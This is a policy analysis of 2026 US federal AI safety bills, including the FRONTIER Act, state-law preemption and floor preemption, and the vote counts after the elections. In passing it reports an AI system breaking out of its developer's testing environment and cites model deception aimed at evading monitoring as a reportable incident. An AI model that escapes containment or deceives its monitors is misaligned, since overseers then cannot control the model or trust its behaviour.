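Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill takes "the current floor on state AI legislation and turns it into a ...". His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state laws. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, used the same metaphor and said the draft traded away state laws on child safety, civil rights and consumer protection "for nothing in return".

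Carson's description is accurate for frontier developers. New York and Illinois require incident reports within 72 hours. The draft would have replaced that deadline with 15 days and barred both states from restoring it. The draft also left out incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, which California covers. In one respect the draft was stricter than any state law, because it required an outside judgment on whether a safety plan is adequate.

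Haworth's claim is weaker because the draft contained substantial federal duties. It would also have left most state civil rights and consumer protection laws in place, since they apply to everyone or concern the use of AI. Haworth had a better case on the child-safety laws that might require retraining a model, because the draft had no federal child-safety rules to replace them.

State attorneys general would have kept a role in enforcing the national rules, but states could not have made those rules stricter. Attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and audits, and could sue a developer for up to $1 million for each day of a violation. If the Justice Department later sued over the same violation, the state's case would pause until the federal one ended.

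The draft tried to address labor leaders' concerns by requiring employers to say in mass-layoff notices when AI was a substantial factor and to estimate its share of the job losses. Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers and Sara Nelson of the Association of Flight Attendants still gave it "a hard no", calling it a giveaway to the AI industry at workers' expense.

NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, backed the effort in general but objected to the "aggressive auditing regime" and data sharing, which it said could expose trade secrets. Few of its smaller members would have had to worry about the audits. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) expected the mandatory duties to affect relatively few leading developers.

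The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, saying it did not "meet the enormity of the moment". Bullock asked in reply which bill did, since most federal AI bills introduced so far had been far more timid. Among Republicans, Chip Roy, a conservative from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter". The White House had been skeptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

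The White House found Obernolte and Trahan's bill less attractive because of the duties that made preemption tolerable to Trahan. The preemption that Obernolte needed put off most of the organized Democrats and some conservatives. Neither sponsor had a leadership post on the Energy and Commerce Committee, as Zweifel-Keegan noted, so they had little power to push the bill through. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers doubted the bill would get out of committee.

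Some opponents seemed open to compromise. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Bullock thought most AI safety groups would support the bill or stay neutral if it overrode only state laws on subjects the federal rules covered.

### The FRONTIER Act

Meanwhile, the administration had begun to control model releases itself. Trump signed an order around the start of June setting up voluntary government reviews of new frontier models. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which effectively forced the company to withdraw the model from the public.

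On 23 July the same six members introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. It kept the June draft's part on frontier models and dropped the sections on education, jobs and research. Houchin said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Obernolte's office.

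The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it. The money thresholds cover the previous three years.

| Tier | Who is in it | What it must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
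| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on developing AI | Publish and follow a safety plan, pay for a yearly audit of whether it does so, and register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on developing AI | Hire a licensed organization to judge, at least every six months, whether the plan is good enough |

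A company that had spent $6 billion on AI and taken in $2 billion over three years, half of it in the last year, would have had to submit its safety plan to outside judgment under the June draft. The July bill, the FRONTIER Act, would place that company in the middle tier, where an auditor checks only whether it follows its plan, much as in Illinois. Neither version would require a published plan from a laboratory with $3 billion from investors and almost no revenue. The July bill would require that laboratory to report incidents, whereas the June draft exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less.

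The sponsors also answered several criticisms. The 72-hour deadline matches New York's and Illinois's, and deception by a model counts as an incident again. The biggest addition would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. The first order would last up to 45 days. The Secretary could then issue 90-day orders, each requiring a new finding, and the company could challenge them in court. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and deliberate ones could lead to prison.

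These orders would be the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The clause appears to be a response to the June export controls. It might not have prevented them, because officials could have cited another ground, such as a lesser danger to national security. But it would let a company challenge that explanation in federal court.

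A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules. In March the White House had asked Congress not to create a new rulemaking body for AI. The sponsors had therefore moved further from its recommendations on federal duties, while asking for less preemption.

### How much state law the FRONTIER Act would displace

Section 9(b) bars states from requiring AI developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits of that work, or report safety incidents. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the clause targets laws closely related to the federal rules, such as those in California, New York and Illinois. This is close to the one-for-one exchange Bullock had recommended.

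The bill then exempts four kinds of state law:

- laws that apply to everyone and do not target AI developers
- rules on the use or deployment of AI, as long as they put no duties on developers concerning how they train, test or release models
- laws that protect minors from harm caused by the use of AI, including age checks and parental controls
- rules on a state government's own purchase and use of AI.

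The exemption for minors expressly covers laws written for AI. It restores Kratsios's January assurance to Congress that states would keep such laws. The White House had appeared to withdraw that assurance in March.

Section 9(b) applies to state laws that impose "new substantive obligations", and the bill does not define "new". If "new" means created after the act passes, California could keep enforcing SB 53, but if it means beyond the federal obligations, the act would override most of SB 53. The sponsors' summary supports the second reading, though the summary is not part of the law.

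The heading of the bill's clause on incident reports mentions only frontier AI, but the text that Trahan's office published covers safety incidents involving any AI model and applies to anyone who builds one. Read literally, the bill would stop a state from requiring the maker of a small companion chatbot to report that the chatbot had encouraged an adult's suicide. No federal agency would receive a report instead, because the federal duty to report covers only frontier developers. If the user were a child, the exemption for minors would probably preserve the state rule.

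The preemption clause also poses a timing problem. It has no starting date of its own, so it would presumably take effect as soon as the bill became law. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, large developers would not have to publish a federal safety plan until 1 January 2028, and the Commerce Department would have until 30 June 2027 to set up a system for receiving incident reports. California's duties would end on the first day under the second reading of "new". The sponsors could delay the clause for a year to avoid the gap that Lofgren and Blackburn had objected to.

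The FRONTIER Act also drops the June draft's three-year limit. It would override fewer state laws than that draft, but would override them until Congress changed the law.

The table compares the two bills with the moratorium the House passed in 2025. All four rules specifically target AI, so they fall within the moratorium as R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025) described it.

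| State rule | 2025 moratorium | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries of training data, as in California's AB 2013 | Blocked | Displaced for three years | Probably survives, because the summaries are not about catastrophic risk |
| Incident reports by frontier developers, as in California's SB 53 | Blocked, with no federal duty instead | Displaced for incidents before release and possibly kept for later ones, with a federal duty to report within 15 days | Probably displaced, with a federal duty to report within 72 hours |
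| Notice to job applicants that an employer uses AI, as in Colorado's SB 189 | Blocked | Survives | Survives |
| Child-safety duties for chatbots | Blocked, unless the rule carried a criminal penalty | Survives if companies can comply without retraining a model, and is otherwise in doubt | Survives under a specific exemption |

The moratorium would have blocked all four rules, and the FRONTIER Act would probably displace one. This narrowing removed most of the grounds for calling the bill an attack on child safety or civil rights, but also most of what Kratsios had promised start-ups. In June, Trahan's office had defended displacing AB 2013 on the grounds that small companies and open-source developers must comply with it as well as the largest laboratories, but that relief was gone by July. Franklin said, correctly, that the bill would spare smaller innovators "unnecessary federal red tape",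 but it would relieve them of very little state regulation.

The remaining bill covers the largest developers and would give them one set of rules on catastrophic risk in place of three. Their gain would be modest because the three state laws are already similar. The stronger argument for the bill is that the federal government could do what no state can do well, such as license auditors and stop a dangerous model nationwide. Subramanyam called the bill "not perfect" but said that Congress needed one that could pass and get the president's signature.

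### The Senate draft and the position at the elections

In September, news reports described a Senate draft that offered more regulation in return for preemption. It included a duty of care, as Blackburn's draft had, and a power to block unsafe models. The FRONTIER Act already has a similar power, but limits it to imminent catastrophes. A broader power could work like a licensing system, depending on how the law defined "unsafe" and who applied the definition.

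California, New York and Illinois put neither requirement on frontier developers, so Democrats would find it harder to say that such a bill traded strong state rules for weak federal ones. The White House and the developers would have more to dislike. In March the White House proposed overriding the same state laws without giving frontier developers any new safety duties.

Congress had enacted none of these proposals by the elections on 3 November. The June draft was a request for comments, and its sponsors had partly replaced it with the FRONTIER Act. That bill had been referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, but LegiScan listed no further action as of 9 September, and neither committee appears to have voted on it before the elections. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

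## The debate after the November 2026 elections

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate, starting in January 2027. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, calls the new majorities "significant". The party still cannot legislate alone. It will have at least the 51 Senate seats needed for control when the vice president belongs to the other party, but fewer than the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster.

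Because of the election result, Obernolte will lose the subcommittee chair he held when he questioned Kratsios. Lofgren, who that day called the December 2025 order unconstitutional, wants to chair the full Science Committee, according to *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal. She said Democrats would work on "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation". The Energy and Commerce Committee would still make the main decision on preemption. Frank Pallone of New Jersey has been its senior Democrat, and the party usually gives the chair to the member in that position.

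Committee chairs can also compel witnesses to testify. In October, Lofgren and other senior House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and report cases in which their AI tools did things their designers had not intended. From January, they can require the companies to answer. Sworn testimony about actual harms would make it harder to argue, as Kratsios did in January 2026, against regulating "hypothetical harms".

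### Trahan's floor

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a new version of the FRONTIER Act that calls for "floor preemption". Broadband Breakfast reported that the act would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. The July version would have barred all new state rules on the subjects it covered, even more protective ones.

The new version would also make the federal duties stricter. Trahan writes that it would give independent evaluators "embedded access" to the largest AI laboratories and require developers to report near misses as well as serious incidents. The government could order specific corrections or pause a model when a developer fails to control catastrophic risk adequately.

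Under the July bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model only after finding that a catastrophe was imminent. If evaluators discovered that a developer let its staff use each new model for a month before testing whether it could help make biological weapons, but nobody was planning an attack, the Secretary could not use this power. The new version would presumably let the government order the developer to test first.

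Trahan attributes the changes to months of feedback and to new risks, including AI systems that improve themselves. The elections probably mattered too, since she writes that requirements like those in the July bill "once felt like the best we could hope for" under Republican control and are now "table stakes".

Obernolte does not appear to have endorsed the new version. Trahan says that she and Obernolte introduced the July bill, but she describes the update as her own work. He would also lose much of what he wanted if the bill set only a floor. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported in July that the sponsors promised uniform national standards in their summary, to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The July bill lapses in early January, so Trahan can introduce her version without him, but she would lose the Republican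 who had done most to make the bill bipartisan.

The uniformity lost under a federal floor depends on the kind of rule. If Congress required incident reports within 72 hours, that deadline would override California's 15-day one, and New York could later shorten its own to 24 hours. A company could probably meet all three requirements by filing one report by the earliest deadline. Other rules are harder to combine. Trahan says California will soon certify the independent evaluators who work with frontier laboratories. If the federal act also required evaluators to have a federal license, as the July bill did, a laboratory might need evaluators with both the license and California's certification.

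Trahan argues that state rules have not hurt the industry, because many of the world's top AI companies are still in California, where a frontier AI law took effect in January. That is a fair point, but the law is mild and has been in force for only eleven months, so it is weak evidence about the stricter laws that a federal floor would allow.

### Who decides which law is more protective

A floor also requires someone to compare state and federal law, and Broadband Breakfast asked who would do it. A judge will make that comparison unless Congress names someone else.

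Suppose a state makes every frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue hire an outside auditor once a year to check whether it follows its own safety plan. Suppose also that the new federal act keeps the three tiers of the July bill. In Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the text of that bill, the outside assessment of the largest developers covers their governance and risk monitoring as well as the adequacy of their plans. The comparison comes out differently for three companies:

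| Company's revenue and AI spending over three years | Federal requirement | State requirement | More protective law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $20 billion and $30 billion | A yearly audit of whether it follows its plan, and a judgment at least every six months on whether the plan is good enough | A yearly audit of whether it follows its plan | Federal |
| $3 billion and $2 billion | A yearly audit of whether it follows its plan | The same | Neither |
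| $1.8 billion and $800 million | No audit | A yearly audit of whether it follows its plan | State |

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the top tier contains roughly five companies. A judge comparing the laws as a whole would therefore have to weigh a deeper check on about five companies against a shallower check on a larger number. The judge could avoid this by comparing the laws company by company, but the state's audit rule would then be valid against some developers and not others.

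The comparison gets harder if each law is stronger in a different way. For example, the state might also make developers publish the auditor's full report, while the federal report stays confidential. The federal assessment would still be more thorough for the largest company, but the public would learn more from the state's. If the judge treats everything about audits as one package, federal law probably overrides the state's rule. If the judge compares the requirements one at a time, the duty to publish survives, and the company has to release a report that Congress may have meant to keep private.

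Congress has dealt with this problem before. A 1999 law on financial privacy preserves state laws that give consumers greater protection, and a federal agency decides which ones do. Any interested party can ask the agency for a decision. The federal rules on medical privacy instead define "more stringent" state laws and leave courts to apply the definition. A state law can meet it, for example, by limiting disclosures that the federal rules would allow.

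An agency could decide before a company had to pay for two audits, whereas a lawsuit might take years. But the obvious agency for AI is the Commerce Department, which Trump has told to list "onerous" state AI laws, and Democrats would probably not trust it with the decision while he is president. A definition would suit them better, although its drafters would have to decide whether frequency, depth or publicity matters most in an audit.

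The simplest solution is to avoid the comparison. Congress could let both laws apply unless a company cannot obey both, and accept a single audit for both if it covers everything each law requires. The company would then face some extra cost but little doubt about its duties.

### A second floor, with a Republican sponsor

Also on 19 November, Sara Jacobs of California, Don Beyer of Virginia and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would require frontier developers to adopt safety frameworks, report incidents and disclose more about their work, with civil penalties for violations. It would also give the government "targeted emergency authority"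 to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

Jacobs calls the plan "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy says it brings in "an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work and leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. The plan is not yet a bill, and Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text and coordinating with the committees responsible.

The two plans are similar enough that a committee could merge them. They differ most clearly on the power to stop a model. The emergency authority in the SAFE AI outline resembles the one in the July FRONTIER Act, while Trahan now wants the government to be able to intervene earlier.

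Beyer's support for a floor is a change of emphasis. In January, he agreed with Obernolte that a meaningful national framework should end the "Tower of Babel" of state laws, but a floor would let states keep adding to that framework. He may expect few later state laws, or he may see less reason to compromise now that his party will control both chambers.

Maloy's support matters more for the vote count because it shows that a Republican can back federal AI requirements without also asking Congress to block stricter state laws. But she is only one member, and no Republican senator has backed her plan.

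Advocacy groups had moved toward supporting minimum standards before the elections. In a letter to Senate leaders dated 16 September and published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they asked for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits and a "strong floor" that states could exceed. The signers included Consumer Reports, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Institute for Family Studies, which has a conservative following.

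The Alliance for Secure AI also signed the September letter. In June its head, Brendan Steinhauser, had seemed willing to let Congress replace a state law with an equally strong federal one. In the letter, the groups asked Congress to leave states free to go further even in that case. They cited the summer's incidents involving AI agents and the accounts of several whistleblowers.

### The votes a bill would need

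The Senate was further behind. Stan (2026) described the September draft in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled and that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the elections.

A bill can become law in 2027 in two ways:

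- With Trump's signature, it needs a majority in the House and, in practice, 60 votes in the Senate. If every Democrat votes yes, a majority of 51 needs nine Republicans, and each additional Democratic seat lowers that number by one.
- Over Trump's veto, it needs two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. A Senate majority of 51 would need 16 Republicans, and a bare House majority of 218 would need 72.

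Democrats could abolish the filibuster, and with it the 60-vote requirement, by a simple majority vote, but the president could still veto their bills. He could also veto a bill passed through budget reconciliation.

Claims Journal reported that Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules. He also wants to override state AI laws, so he would dislike both parts of a bill that adds federal duties and lets states go further. The table shows how four kinds of bill would fare.

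| Bill | Democrats | Republicans in Congress | Trump | Prospects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Override of state laws with few federal duties, as in the March 2026 framework | Against, and they control what comes to a vote | Mostly for | For | Almost none |
| Strong federal duties with a floor | Mostly for | A few for | Probably against | Needs enough Republicans to override a veto |
| Strong federal duties with a ceiling on rules for frontier developers | Divided | Divided | Uncertain | Possible |
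| A ceiling on some of those rules and a floor on the rest | Possibly for | Possibly for | Uncertain | Possible |

The third bill is roughly the July FRONTIER Act with stricter duties. It might attract Democrats such as Josh Gottheimer, who found the March framework too weak on consumer protection. Trump's advisers have resisted strict duties on developers, but their June offer on online safety shows they are willing to trade. Democratic leaders would still have to bring the bill to a vote even though many of their members prefer a federal floor. They would have little reason to do this unless the federal rules were clearly stronger than those of California, New York and Illinois.

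The fourth bill would divide the rules by subject. Congress could set one deadline and one form for incident reports and bar states from changing either, while letting states require stricter audits. Companies would avoid most duplicate paperwork, and states could still respond if the federal audits proved weak. An expiry date could also make a ceiling easier to accept, which was the purpose of the three-year limit in the June draft.

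A larger Democratic majority makes the first route easier but does much less for the second. With 54 seats, Democrats would need six Republicans to end a filibuster but still 13 to override a veto. Trump's signature would therefore help them more than a few extra Republican votes, and preemption is the concession most likely to get it.

### Year-end bills

Republicans keep control of both chambers until early January. The annual defense bill, which they tried to use in 2025 to override state AI laws, was again unfinished in the autumn. By mid-October, the House had passed its version, but the Senate's had gone no further than the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The two chambers still had to agree on a final text.

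Supporters of preemption have only until January to act while their own party's leaders decide what comes to a vote. But both the defense bill and an ordinary spending bill need 60 votes in the Senate, and Democrats have less reason to compromise than they had a year earlier. A Democrat who wants federal rules can get a better offer by waiting until January. By the end of November, Congress had still not passed a statute overriding state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast.

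Democrats could use the same method in 2027. Ed Mills, who manages policy research at the financial firm Raymond James, told Reuters that they might put AI regulation into the routine bills that Congress must pass each year. Trump could veto such a bill, but that has failed before. In December 2020 he vetoed the defense bill, partly because it did not repeal a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits, and Congress overrode him with large bipartisan majorities.

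The example helps Democrats less than it seems to. In 2020 both parties had already agreed on the text, and Trump was demanding an addition. In 2027 Democrats would be adding something disputed, and Republican senators could block the bill before it reached the president. Negotiators could also leave out a federal floor to protect the rest of the bill, as they did with preemption in 2025.

### The case that a national standard is now more likely

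Mills thinks the chance of legislation is "much higher than people anticipate", because a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), published by the legal site Lawfare, also argues that the elections could bring a federal standard, though they will not end the patchwork of state laws.

One reason to agree is that the new majority wants federal rules for their own sake, and its members will write the first drafts from January. That would partly answer Lofgren's and Blackburn's objection to giving up state rules before federal ones exist.

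Republicans and AI companies also have more to lose from delay. New York's and Illinois's frontier laws take effect on 1 January 2027, and Trahan writes that New York's governor wants to build on that state's law. Each new state law makes a single federal rule more valuable to companies that operate in every state. Some Republicans who rejected strict federal duties in 2026 may prefer them to another year of state laws.

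Voters also seem to want action. In an October Reuters poll, most thought the administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough and wanted new rules. Trahan adds that voters in ten states decided more than 40 local measures on data centers and chose limits in all but one case. The poll is better evidence because the local votes were about data centers, which even the White House's March framework would have let communities keep out through zoning.

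The strongest reason for doubt is that many Democrats can accept a deadlock. If Congress passes nothing, their states can keep regulating, and the administration has not yet persuaded a court to strike down a state AI law. These Democrats will accept a federal ceiling on state rules only if they want something states cannot provide, such as the power to stop a dangerous model nationwide. Trahan says she wants the federal act now because the risks "are not waiting for the next election".

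Trump has shown little sign of moving toward her. Three days after the elections, he said he would work with states that "want to become RICH" by embracing AI, but did not explain how. A serious AI incident could change his position or give Republicans a reason to override him. It could also lead states to pass stricter laws within weeks, and Congress would then have to decide whether to override those too.
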